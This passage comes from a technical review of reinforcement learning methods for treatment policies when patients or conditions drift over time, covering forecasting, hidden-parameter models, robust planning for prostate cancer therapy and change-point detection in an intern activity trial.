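An ordinary regression would fail here because its inputs are noisy estimates. Suppose a policy's true performance each day is 0.95 times the previous day's. If the noise in the estimates is as large as the values, ordinary regression gives a coefficient of about 0.475, and the forecast roughly halves every day. To correct this, OPEN first predicts each day's performance from earlier information (an instrumental variable) and uses that prediction as the input instead of the noisy estimate. This works because the previous day's estimate is related to today's true performance but not to the error in today's estimate.

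OPEN allows the patient to change in response to treatment, but it assumes that the pattern of change stays fixed. The rule that relates a policy's expected performance today to yesterday's performance and treatment must be the same in the first year as in the fifth. Past performance must also contain enough information to predict future performance. Chandak and colleagues give the counterexample of a motor that degrades without any visible effect until it breaks. A drug that slowly damages the kidneys while the patient feels well would pose the same problem.

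### OPEN's results for diabetes and air ambulances

One of OPEN's two medical tests used a diabetes simulator. OPEN predicted a policy's performance over the next 200 days from 2,000 days of data collected under a different policy. Under drift, its predictions were more accurate than those of Prognosticator's weighted estimator. But the insulin sensitivity oscillated regardless of the doses, so the test contained no active drift and the correction for treatment effects was unnecessary. OPEN's advantage came from predicting each day from earlier days instead of fitting one curve to the whole history, as Prognosticator does. Prognosticator missed the trend when it used too few cosine waves, and it fitted noise and extrapolated badly when it used too many.

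The other test involved air ambulances in a conflict zone, with four aircraft serving 34 areas. The rate of urgent calls rose and fell on its own (passive drift), while each aircraft became slower the more it flew (active drift). OPEN again predicted better than both Prognosticator's estimator and methods that ignored the drift. However, the wear affected the aircraft, not the patients. Neither test shows that OPEN can predict drug tolerance or other lasting effects of treatment on the body.

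OPEN also evaluates policies without searching for better ones. It gives a single number without a confidence interval, and its errors were sometimes large when drift was fast. Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". So for active drift, OPEN offers no equivalent of SPIN's safety test.

### Trends, probabilities and overlap in real patients

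Prognosticator and SPIN require a smooth trend. Suppose a dosing policy earns a reward of 10 a day for 15 days, then 4 a day after the patient starts taking steroid tablets, which raise glucose. On day 20, a straight line fitted to the whole history forecasts about 5 for the next day, which is close to 4. But it forecasts about 2 for day 30, because fitting a line to a single drop produces a continuing decline. A more flexible curve would follow the drop more closely but could extrapolate even less reliably. OPEN can in principle handle jumps that follow a repeating pattern, but new steroid prescriptions usually don't follow one. Statistical tests can show that a curve fits the past badly, but a good fit doesn't prove that the trend will continue.

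All three methods also need the probability of every past action. Simulators and randomized trials record these probabilities, but a medical record contains only the dose the doctor gave, so an analyst has to estimate how likely each dose was. Small errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, the importance weight after the 13 decisions of an average sepsis stay is almost four times too large. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities could make SPIN approve harmful policies more often.

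Even exact probabilities don't help if past treatment hardly varied. An insulin pump with fixed settings always gives the same dose in the same situation, so its records don't show what another dose would have done. The simulations avoid this problem by adding randomness. In OPEN's diabetes test, the data came from an equal mixture of the policy under evaluation, which was nearly optimal, and completely random choices. The mixture was therefore at least half as likely as the evaluated policy to choose any given action, so no single decision could have an importance weight above 2. With four decisions a day, a day's weight could not exceed 16, and the product of two days' weights, which OPEN uses, could not exceed 256. An ethics committee would not let half of a real patient's insulin settings be random for 2,000 days, which is more than five years.

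Smaller random changes around the doctor's prescription would be safer, but the policy could then move only in small steps. In the earlier example with four draws a day, 2,000 days of data would be worth about 740 days after the policy shifted by half a standard deviation, 37 after a shift of one, and less than one after a shift of two. A real system would have to move towards a better dose gradually and collect new data at each step, while the patient continued to change.

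### Forecasting errors in the measurements

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORL, a forecasting method for a different kind of change. FORL assumes that the dynamics and rewards stay fixed but the measurements are off by an unknown amount, which usually stays constant throughout an episode. In diabetes, this would be like a glucose sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too high all of one day and 10 mg/dL too low all of the next. The patient would respond to insulin the same way on both days, but a policy that used the uncorrected readings would give the wrong dose.

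Before an episode, FORL uses a general-purpose forecasting model called Lag-Llama to predict the measurement error from past errors. These past errors become known only at intervals, much as an occasional laboratory test might reveal a sensor's error. During the episode, a second model generates possible true states from the recent actions and the changes in the measurements. A constant error does not affect these changes. For example, if a robot in a maze moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall, whatever its position sensor shows. For each measured quantity, FORL then selects the forecast value closest to one of these possible states.

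Ada and colleagues tested FORL on mazes and robot tasks, with measurement errors taken from real time series. In a medium-sized maze, the average score was 10.0 without correction, 37.2 with Lag-Llama's forecast alone and 74.1 with FORL. The gain was much smaller in a kitchen task for a robot arm, where the scores were 13.8, 18.1 and 21.3. When past errors were unavailable, the second model alone still scored about two and a half times as high as the uncorrected policy.

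None of these tasks involves patients, and it is uncertain whether FORL would transfer to them. In the maze, FORL can infer the robot's position because walls stop the robot in some places and not in others. If a unit of insulin lowered glucose by 40 mg/dL at every glucose level, FORL could not infer the true level from the change after a dose. FORL also depends on fixed dynamics. If the patient became more sensitive to insulin, glucose would fall more than expected after each dose, and FORL could treat the change in the patient as a sensor error.

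## Inferring hidden patient traits or planning for the worst case

Forecasting methods such as Prognosticator predict only the reward that a policy would earn, while other methods model the patient's response to treatment. Because that response is uncertain, a learner can either infer how the patient responds now and treat accordingly, or choose a policy that works acceptably across a range of possible responses. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly in simulators.

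### A transition function with a hidden trait

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* introduced a model for families of similar but not identical systems. Applied to medicine, the model assumes that all patients share one transition function $T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$, but each has their own value of the hidden parameter $\theta$. An algorithm that has already learned the shared function only has to estimate $\theta$ for a new patient, which takes far less data than learning the patient's dynamics from scratch. In the standard version, as summarised in *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), $\theta$ is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end.

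Bayes' rule turns a few observed steps into an estimate:

$$\Pr(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\Pr(\theta)\prod_{i}T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\theta).$$

Suppose half of all patients are insulin-sensitive, so that one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL on average, and half are resistant, with an average drop of 30. The drop varies from dose to dose with a standard deviation of 20. If a new patient's first unit lowers glucose by 50, the probability that the patient is sensitive rises from 50% to 62%. After six doses with that same result, it is 95%, and after ten it is 99.3%.

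If the patient then becomes resistant and every further unit lowers glucose by 30, the evidence from each new dose cancels the evidence from one old dose, so the estimate favours resistance only from the eleventh new dose. The same delay occurred in the prompt example, where the good weeks kept outweighing the bad ones.

The remedy is to let $\theta$ change over time. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which is not about medicine, adds a second transition function to the model for the hidden parameter. If the learner in the insulin example assumes a 5% chance of a switch between doses, its estimate favours resistance after four new doses instead of eleven. But it can never become as certain, and ten doses that each lower glucose by 50 give a probability of 92% instead of 99.3%. The 5% is also a guess, since one patient's data contain very few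 switches to estimate it from.

### HIV treatment after one exploratory course

The best-known medical test assumed that $\theta$ stays fixed. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, used a simulator of HIV infection with six blood markers, such as viral load and counts of infected immune cells. Every five days the policy prescribes one of two classes of drug, both or neither, and an episode lasts 200 decisions, or 1,000 days. The simulator has 22 hidden parameters, which set rates such as infection and cell death. The method does not try to recover all 22, but learns five numbers per patient that stand in for them:

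1. Train a neural network on data from five simulated patients. It predicts the next state from the current state, the treatment and the patient's five numbers.
2. Treat a new patient for one exploratory episode.
3. Hold the network fixed and adjust the five numbers until its predictions match what happened. Then alternate small updates to the network and to the numbers.
4. Use the fitted model to simulate 500 further episodes, and train a policy on them.

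After that single exploratory episode, the full method's policy for the new patient was close to optimal, while a model fitted to the new patient alone was useless. A single average model for all patients gave a better policy than the patient-only model, and a version in which the five numbers could only mix a fixed set of responses did better still, but neither matched the full method. Patients in this simulator differ enough that treating them all as average makes the policy noticeably worse.

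The data requirements were unrealistic, however. Each training patient supplied 500 episodes, or nearly 1,400 years of treatment. The exploratory episode lasted 2.7 years, under a policy that picked drugs at random. Killian and colleagues excluded simulated patients whose altered parameters made the system unstable, and the method needs a signal when one patient ends and another begins. So the result shows that a learner can identify a fixed trait from one long and varied course of treatment, but it gives little evidence about a trait that changes in the second year.

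### When the hidden trait changes mid-episode

Later work drops the assumption that $\theta$ is fixed and often uses *meta-learning*, in which a learner trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A neural network called a context encoder turns recent steps into a short list of numbers $z$, and the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ depends on the state and $z$. This approach doesn't need a formula for $\theta$, as long as $z$ captures whatever matters for treatment.

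*Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, WISDOM, for hidden conditions that change within an episode at random intervals, on average every 60 steps. WISDOM applies a wavelet transform to the sequence of $z$ values. The simplest wavelet transform takes each pair of neighbouring values and computes a scaled average, which reflects the trend, and a scaled difference, which shows sudden changes. Repeating this on the averages shows slower and slower trends. WISDOM starts with this simple transform and adjusts it during training.

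On eight robot-arm tasks, WISDOM succeeded 97% of the time on average. An ordinary RL algorithm that doesn't try to infer the hidden condition averaged 66%. Surprisingly, two methods built specifically for changing conditions averaged only 7% and 12%. A policy that acts on a bad inference can therefore do much worse than one that makes no inference.

WISDOM also adapted best in the diabetes simulator. Two of its rivals struggled when the sizes of both lunch and dinner varied, possibly because the glucose records under different conditions look too similar to tell apart. But this test varied food intake while the patient's physiology stayed the same. A large lunch raises glucose within hours, which makes it easier to detect than a slow loss of insulin sensitivity.

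### Personal glucose models for unfamiliar patients

Inference can also serve as a safety check on an existing policy. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms, all designed to respect safety limits, on simulated patients from three age groups and with three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. Policies that were safe for the training patients often broke the limits for new patients, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption differed.

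Their remedy, called a shield, forecasts glucose for the doses that the policy is most likely to give and discourages those that would take it out of range. The forecasting model contains $K$ patterns of glucose change shared by all patients. For each patient, it finds the mixture $w$ that best explains that patient's past readings:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\;\lVert \tilde G w-\tilde y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

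where $\tilde y$ holds the observed glucose changes, $\tilde G$ the changes that each pattern predicts, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The weights play the role of $\theta$, and a computer can refit them in an instant as new readings arrive.

With the shield, time in range (the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) rose by 13–14% for the strongest algorithms. Inference probably didn't cause most of this gain, because personalising the forecasting model reduced its prediction error by only 1–7%, and part of the shield is a fixed rule that blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate whenever glucose falls below 60 mg/dL. The study also tested differences between patients, not changes within one patient, so it doesn't show how quickly the weights adapt when a patient's dynamics change.

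Adapting to a patient directly from daily results can be slow. In *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026) adjusted an insulin controller a little each day for 100 simulated adults whose meals and insulin sensitivity varied. Time in the target glucose range improved by 2% after 4 weeks, 3% after 8 and 4% after 17. That pace may suit long-term diabetes care, but it may be too slow for intensive care, where insulin sensitivity can rise by about 80% in half a day.

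### World models learned from hospital records

Most diseases have no simulator, so researchers try to learn one from records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, define a world model as a learned transition function $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for simulating what would happen under different treatments. They warn that errors compound over many steps. If each simulated step had an independent 95% chance of being realistic, only 46% of 15-step futures would be realistic throughout.

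*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) learned world models from the data of 21,233 patients with sepsis and 21,595 on mechanical ventilation. An encoder condenses a patient's irregular measurements, and the time since each was taken, into a hidden state. The policy trains first on 50 recorded steps followed by 10 imagined ones, then on entirely imagined futures of 15 steps. Lengthening the imagined part of the first phase from 10 to 30 steps lowered one off-policy evaluation score from 0.27 to 0.22, as would be expected if the model's errors compound.

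Xu and colleagues estimate that under the new policy, mortality would be 14.25% for sepsis, compared with 22–25% under clinicians, and 12.44% for ventilation, compared with 18.27%. These estimates are weak evidence because they depend on the relation between predicted reward and mortality under clinicians' care, which may not hold under the new policy. The sepsis estimate also falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 14.6% to 17.5%. The results don't show whether the world model would stay accurate as hospitals and patients change.

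Hidden confounding can also bias inference from records, because doctors may base treatment on frailty that they notice but don't record. Suppose half of all patients are frail, and that aggressive treatment lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in frail patients and from 12% to 10% in the others. If doctors give it to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the rest, mortality in the records is 34% with aggressive treatment and about 20% without, even though the treatment lowers mortality in both groups. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a nine-hour treatment episode with this kind of hidden frailty. Its corrected model tracked patients over several steps better than a model that ignored the confounding, but researchers know how confounding arises in a simulator.

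*EpiCare*, a benchmark by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, gives a clearer idea of how much data inference needs. It simulates eight artificial diseases in which the patient moves between hidden states and the best of 16 treatments depends on the state. The policies received the last treatment and the patient's symptoms throughout the episode. With 131,072 training episodes per disease, nearly seven times the number of patients in the sepsis data from the first section, four of the six offline RL methods outperformed a simulated clinician who could not identify the hidden state. The advantage did not hold up with the small or moderate datasets typical of healthcare. Several standard off-policy evaluation methods also failed to predict how well the policies would do, which is a further reason to distrust the mortality estimates for sepsis.

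### The robust Bellman equation

Worst-case planning does not require the learner to identify $\theta$. It replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of permitted ones and values each action by the least favourable member:

$$Q^{\text{rob}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\max_{a'}Q^{\text{rob}}(s',a').$$

If the set contains only one transition function, this is the ordinary Bellman optimality equation. An MDP with such a set is called a *robust MDP*, and the size of the set is its *radius*. One way to define a radius $\rho$ between 0 and 1 is to list several variants of the dynamics and let an imaginary adversary choose the variant with probability $\rho$, while chance chooses it otherwise. For a single decision, the value of a treatment is then

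$$(1-\rho)\times\text{average over variants}+\rho\times\text{worst variant}.$$

Suppose drug A gives 90 good days on average but 30 in its worst variant, and drug B gives 78 on average and 70 at worst. At a radius of 0.1, A scores 84 and B about 77, so the robust policy chooses A. At 0.5, A scores 60 and B 74. The policy switches to B at a radius of about 0.23. Compared with A, B gives patients 12 fewer good days on average if the adversary never acts, but 40 more in the worst case.

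The minimum is inside the equation, so the adversary can choose again at every step. This suits dynamics that can change abruptly at any time, but it is too pessimistic about a fixed unknown trait. It allows for an unrealistic patient who is insulin-sensitive whenever the dose is high and resistant whenever the dose is low.

### Pausing a prostate cancer drug

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed medical test of worst-case planning, which concerns abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cancer cells and lets resistant ones grow without competition. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug so that sensitive cells survive and limit the growth of resistant ones. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused treatment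 when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its original level and resumed it when PSA returned to that level. The median time to progression under this rule, called AT50, was more than double that of patients who received continuous treatment during the same period.

The simulator describes the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$ with two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau}=r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau}=r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right).$$

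Here $\tau$ is time in days, $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a break, $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates. With $\lambda=0.95$, treatment cuts the room for sensitive cells to 5%. At the fitted competition strength of $\alpha=6$, a small resistant population stops growing once sensitive cells fill a sixth of the available room, compared with half at $\alpha=2$. Earlier researchers estimated $\alpha$ and a common growth factor $\beta$ from the PSA records of only 32 patients, so both could easily be wrong.

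Each 28-day month, for up to 65 months, the policy decides whether to treat. It receives the history of PSA relative to its starting value, but not the cell numbers or the parameters. It must treat at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above its starting value. The outcome is the number of months before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size. The study does not model survival or side effects.

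### Training against an adversary

Ordinary RL was trained with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed at their fitted values. For robust RL, Xie and colleagues drew 32 variants of the dynamics, with $\alpha$ between about 2 and 18 and $\beta$ within roughly a quarter of its fitted value. A second neural network, the adversary, was trained to choose a variant each month that would shorten the time to progression, based on the PSA reading, the previous treatment and the time elapsed. The patient followed that variant with probability $\rho$ and a random one otherwise. Training alternated between the two networks, with four adversary updates for each policy update.

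Xie and colleagues trained robust policies at radii of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, then tested all policies on 1,000 simulated patients at radii from 0 to 1. For each test with a radius above 0, they trained a new adversary against the finished policy. At radius 0 there is no adversary, but the dynamics still change at random every month. The table gives the mean number of progression-free months.

| Test condition | Ordinary RL | Robust RL, trained at 0.1 | Robust RL, trained at 0.5 | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
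|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted dynamics, no change | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.45 | 29.58 | 15.81 |
| Radius 0 | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.07 | 19.04 | 16.11 |
| Radius 0.25 | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.50 | 17.92 | 15.68 |
| Radius 0.5 | 30.98 | 37.88 | 39.72 | 15.51 | 14.56 |
| Radius 1 | 17.46 | 23.38 | 25.08 | 11.65 | 12.72 |
| Radius 1, new variants | 17.44 | 19.48 | 20.13 | 12.11 | 13.31 |

When the parameters don't shift, robust training shortens progression-free time by 1.6 to 2.2 months, or 3–4%, compared with ordinary RL. At radius 1, it lengthens that time by up to 7.6 months. Robust policies also improve from the first row to the second because the average $\alpha$ of the variants is above 6, which helps the sensitive cells suppress the resistant ones. Ordinary RL got worse despite this advantage, so it had become closely tuned to one pair of parameters. Its results also varied more between training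 runs. At radius 1, three runs of ordinary RL that differed only in their random seed scored 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months, while the three runs of the policy trained at radius 0.5 were within about one month of each other.

In the last row, the adversary chose from 32 new variants drawn from the same distribution, and the gain over ordinary RL fell from 7.6 months to 2.7. Much of the protection at radius 1 was therefore specific to the variants used in training. All these figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because a trained adversary may not find the true worst case.

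It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed. The policy trained at radius 0.1 faced random variants in 90% of months, yet it did about as well as the others at low radii. Raising the training radius to 0.5 added 1.7 months at radius 1, but only 0.65 months on the new variants. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on random monthly changes alone, which would have separated the benefit of varied dynamics from that of worst-case planning. My guess is that most of the benefit came from varied dynamics.

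AT50's poor result depends partly on how the study defines progression. Because visits are 28 days apart, a tumour can grow from below its original size to 20% above it during a single break, and the simulator counts this as progression. If only growth during treatment counts, AT50 reaches 52.60 months and RL reaches 53.79, the same as a rule that withholds the drug whenever permitted. Xie and colleagues reasonably argue that a large tumour is dangerous whether or not the patient is on the drug. Still, ordinary RL's 21-month advantage over AT50 in the first row comes mostly from timing breaks around monthly visits.

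### Speed of learning and speed of change

In the insulin example, it took six doses to identify the patient's type with 95% confidence. If the type lasts for hundreds of doses, inferring it should work better than planning for the worst case, because the patient spends nearly all that time on the right dose. If the type changes every five doses, the estimate is usually out of date, and a cautious dose is better. To bring glucose from 200 to 120 mg/dL, a sensitive patient needs 1.6 units and a resistant one about 2.7. Giving 1.6 units to a resistant patient leaves glucose at 152, which is still in range, but giving 2.7 to a sensitive patient lowers it to about 67, which is too low. Worst-case planning is most attractive when, as here, one mistake is much more harmful than the other.

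The experiments offer limited support for this reasoning. Inference worked in the HIV simulator, where the trait never changed and the exploratory episode was long. It gave mixed results on the robot tasks, where conditions changed about every 60 steps.

The prostate cancer study comes closest to a direct comparison. Xie and colleagues also trained policies on a broader population in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed between patients. For ordinary RL, the parameters stayed fixed within each patient, so the policy could learn to infer them from the PSA history. Training on many different patients did not prepare this policy for changes within a patient. On the 32 patients fitted to clinical data, it achieved 48.59 months when the dynamics stayed fixed, compared with 45.77 for the robust policy trained at 0.5. When the dynamics changed at random every month, the ordinary policy achieved 46.14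 months and the robust policy 53.31. At radius 1, the figures were 13.64 and 21.18.

The robust policy also uses the PSA history, so it combines inference with caution. It can start cautiously and adjust as evidence accumulates, which seems more sensible than relying on either approach alone.

It is less clear whether worst-case planning is the better choice when early data are scarce, since none of these studies varied the amount of early data while holding the speed of change constant. The nearest evidence is a test that added random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings, making each one less informative. Ordinary RL fell from 50.35 to 32.96 months, while the robust policy trained at 0.25 reached 38.65. A policy trained on noisy readings reached 44.49, so training for the specific problem worked better than general worst-case planning.

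### The drift built into each simulator

Most of these methods met the kind of variation that their designers had prepared them for.

| Study | What varied in the test | What the method had prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Killian and colleagues | Traits that differ between patients and never change | The same |
| Kwon and colleagues | Physiology that differs between patients | Patients as mixtures of shared patterns |
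| Wang and colleagues | Food intake, at random intervals | Hidden conditions that change at random intervals |
| Hargrave and colleagues | Hidden disease state, under fixed rules | Policies that use the patient's history |
| Xie and colleagues | Competition and growth, every month | Monthly changes in the same two parameters |

The new variants in the prostate cancer study are a partial exception, and they removed nearly two thirds of the robust policy's gain at radius 1. But they changed only the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, not the two equations. Real tumours can develop new mechanisms of resistance to abiraterone during treatment. Such a change would probably persist instead of being redrawn every month, and it might make sensitive cells resistant, which the equations do not allow. A harder test would train the policy on one tumour model and evaluate it on another with a different structure.

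## Detecting change points in data from a randomized health trial

The simulators in the previous sections contain only the drift their designers put in. A *micro-randomized trial*, which re-randomizes each participant at many decision times, gives researchers data with real drift. Because the trial assigns treatment at random, researchers can't mistake a change in doctors' habits for a change in how people respond.

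Li and colleagues developed a statistical test for change points and applied it to the Intern Health Study, a trial of phone prompts for first-year doctors. The test finds the latest change point, and an ordinary offline RL algorithm then trains only on data collected since. This method uses the data to choose the cut-off, whereas the best fixed window depends on the unknown speed of drift.

### Why the test compares Q-functions

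A test for drift could check several things. For finite sets of states and actions, Li and colleagues prove that constant dynamics and rewards imply a constant Q-function for every fixed policy, which in turn implies a constant optimal Q-function $Q^*$, which implies a constant best policy.

Their test looks for changes in $Q^*$, mostly for practical reasons. Testing the dynamics would require modelling how every state variable evolves. For the four variables in the Intern Health Study, even a simple normal model has four means and ten variances and covariances, all of which may depend on the state and the action, whereas $Q^*$ is a single number for each state and action. There are far too many policies to test all their Q-functions. Testing the best policy directly would be ideal, but a tiny change in the estimates can flip the recommended action, which makes the sampling error very hard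 to work out.

A drawback of testing for changes in $Q^*$ is that $Q^*$ can change while the best policy stays the same. For example, better nursing might improve the outcome of every treatment equally. The test should then detect a change, and the learner would discard data that could still be used to rank the treatments correctly.

### From two fitted Q-functions to a p-value

To test whether anything changed between times $T_0$ and $T$, the method proceeds as follows:

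1. Pick a candidate time $u$ between $T_0$ and $T$, but not too close to either end, where there would be too few data to fit a Q-function.
2. Use fitted Q-iteration to estimate $Q^*$ twice, once from the data before $u$ and once from the data after it.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over all recorded states and actions, and multiply it by a weight that depends on $u$.
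4. Repeat this for every candidate time and keep the largest result.

With $n$ recorded steps in total, the test statistic is

$$\max_{u}\;\sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\frac1n\sum_{i,t}\Big|\hat Q_{[T_0,u]}(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})-\hat Q_{[u,T]}(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})\Big| .$$

The difference is weighted because a candidate change point near one end leaves little data on one side, which makes the difference noisier. In the simplest case, where each estimate is an average of independent observations, the weight exactly cancels this extra noise.

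In the example from the first section, a prompt added 300 steps a day for 20 weeks and then reduced steps by 200 a day for 6 weeks. Suppose the test compared only the average effect of a prompt before and after each candidate change point. At week 20, the difference is 500 steps and the weight is 0.42, so the weighted difference is 211. At week 13, the later period mixes good and bad weeks, so the difference is only 231 and the weighted difference is 115. At week 23, the earlier period includes three of the bad weeks, and the weighted difference is 139. The maximum is at week 20, when the effect changed.

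Even without a change, noise makes the statistic positive, so the method needs to know how large it would be by chance. It starts from the error that the fitted Q-function makes at each recorded step,

$$\delta_{i,t}=R_{i,t}+\gamma\max_a\hat Q(S_{i,t+1},a)-\hat Q(S_{i,t},A_{i,t}).$$

If nothing changed and the fit is good, these errors average to zero. The *multiplier bootstrap* multiplies each error by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, which keeps the typical size of the errors but removes any systematic pattern. A formula then calculates the differences between Q-functions that the new errors would have caused, without refitting anything. Li and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times, and each repetition gives an artificial statistic. The p-value is the fraction of these that exceed the real statistic, so if 30 do, it is 0.015.

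Li and colleagues also offer two versions of the test that use the largest difference over all states and actions instead of the average. One of them divides each difference by its standard error, which makes it the most sensitive of the three but the most prone to false alarms. In most of their simulations, any two versions gave the same result more than 95% of the time. The paper as published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025 adds ways of combining all three p-values. Two of these controlled false alarms in large samples and detected changes at least about as well as the individual tests, while Fisher's method, the classical way of combining p-values, gave too many false alarms.

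The proof that the p-values are correct assumes that one action is better than the others by a clear margin in every state. This is a strong assumption for a health app, since a prompt may well make no difference to someone who has already walked 12,000 steps. Li and colleagues suggest splitting the data, which removes the need for a unique best action but makes the test less sensitive.

### Working back from the present

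A single test can show that something changed within a stretch of data, but not when. To find the latest change, Li and colleagues test a short stretch that ends at the present, then a slightly longer one, and so on until a test rejects. The learner trains on the longest stretch tested before that rejection, or on all the data if no test rejects. In the prompt example, stretches of up to 6 weeks contain only bad weeks. Longer ones also include good weeks, so with enough users a test soon rejects.

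The procedure can run repeatedly while an app is in use. After each new batch of data, it searches for a change since the last one it found and retrains the policy. The app then follows the new policy, with occasional random actions.

Testing many stretches raises the chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The actual rate should be much lower, because the stretches overlap heavily and Li and colleagues combine p-values cautiously. The Q-functions use randomly generated features, so the researchers run every test with several random seeds. They multiply each p-value by ten, cap it at 1 and take the tenth percentile of the results. The combined p-value is below 0.05 only if at least roughly a tenth of the seeds give a p-value below 0.005.

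### Abrupt, gradual and barely visible changes

In their main simulations, Li and colleagues followed 25 or 100 people for 100 time points and changed either the dynamics or the reward function at time 50. When the tested period contained no change, the tests falsely detected one at about the intended rate. When the period began before time 50, the tests detected the change more often if there were more people or if the period included more data from before the change.

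With 25 people and a stretch of data that extended only five time points past the change, the tests had less power to detect gradual changes than abrupt ones. This is as expected, because towards the end of a gradual change the old data already look much like the new. The estimated times of gradual changes were also more spread out and slightly late. This is a problem for health apps, where researchers worry most about users slowly getting tired of the messages. Drift that never stops is harder still, because there is no stable recent stretch to find.

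Another simulation imitated the Intern Health Study, with 100 people, 50 time points and an abrupt change at time 25. The tests gave too many false alarms when the stretch began exactly at the change, although every data point in it followed the new dynamics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first few states after the change, whose distribution was still very different from the one the new dynamics eventually produce. In theory $Q^*$ doesn't depend on the distribution of states, but a fitted approximation does, because it fits best where the data are. When the stretch began five time points later, the tests no longer gave too many false alarms. The estimated change point was therefore usually 30 instead of 25, so the learner lost a fifth of its usable data, but the data it kept all followed the new dynamics.

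Li and colleagues also tested whether finding changes leads to better decisions. They let algorithms choose actions for 200 simulated people over a further 200 time points, with a new change about every 50 time points and a check for changes every 15. Their method produced much higher rewards than a learner that used all past data. It usually did as well as or better than methods that give recent data more weight, whose results were sensitive to how fast the weights declined. It also did better than Padakandla and colleagues' change detector in most settings. That detector monitors the overall distribution of states and rewards, so it can detect a change when the behaviour policy is new, even if people respond as before.

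These simulations favour change detection because every change reversed the effect of the action. A policy learned from data just before the latest change would therefore choose the wrong action. The gains in average reward were much smaller when treatment effects were weaker.

### 26 weeks of activity messages for new doctors

The first year of medical training in the United States is stressful, with long hours and little sleep. The 2018 Intern Health Study sent interns messages meant to improve their activity, sleep and mood. Each week for 26 weeks, the study randomized every intern, with a 1/4 probability of receiving activity suggestions that week. Fitbits recorded steps and sleep, and the interns rated their mood daily.

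Li and colleagues treated each week as one decision. The state was the previous week's steps, sleep and mood, plus the steps from the week before that, and the reward was the average daily step count in the current week. They analysed emergency medicine (141 interns), pediatrics (211) and family practice (125) separately, because work schedules differ so much that a change may not reach all specialties at once. They used the first 22 weeks to find change points and train policies, and the last 4 to evaluate the policies with fitted Q-evaluation. In searching for change points, they considered recent stretches of 5 to 18 weeks.

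In emergency medicine, the method kept the last 6 of the 22 training weeks. In pediatrics it kept the last 5, the shortest period the search allowed. In family practice most p-values were close to 1, so it kept all 22 weeks. The table gives the estimated steps per day for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95. "Random cut-off" means training on data since a randomly chosen time. The last column shows the trial's own policy of sending messages a quarter of the time.

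| Specialty | Since the detected change | All 22 weeks | Random cut-off | Trial's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 8,237 / 8,296 | 8,108 / 8,128 | 8,115 / 8,080 | 7,824 / 7,777 |
| Pediatrics | 7,883 / 7,849 | 7,925 / 7,960 | 7,808 / 7,815 | 7,731 / 7,721 |
| Family practice | 8,063 / 7,984 | 8,063 / 7,984 | 7,984 / 7,969 | 7,968 / 7,957 |

Compared with training on all 22 weeks, discarding the old data raised daily steps by about 130 to 170 in emergency medicine, lowered them by about 40 to 110 in pediatrics, and made no difference in family practice. In emergency medicine, a random cut-off did about as well as using all the data, so the gain seems to depend on cutting in the right place, not just on using less data.

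The loss in pediatrics cancels much of the gain in emergency medicine because pediatrics has more interns. Across all 477 interns, change detection added an average of about 19 steps a day at a discount factor of 0.9 and less than one step at 0.95. An early preprint by Li and colleagues stated in its introduction that the method led to an average of 100 extra steps a day in some specialties. The 2025 version drops that statement, although the results in the table are the same in both.

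### Why old data helped in pediatrics

In pediatrics, the p-values fell and then rose again as the tested stretch grew longer. If there had been only one change, adding older data should normally have strengthened the evidence for it. Li and colleagues conclude that there were probably two changes, and that the second restored something close to the original dynamics.

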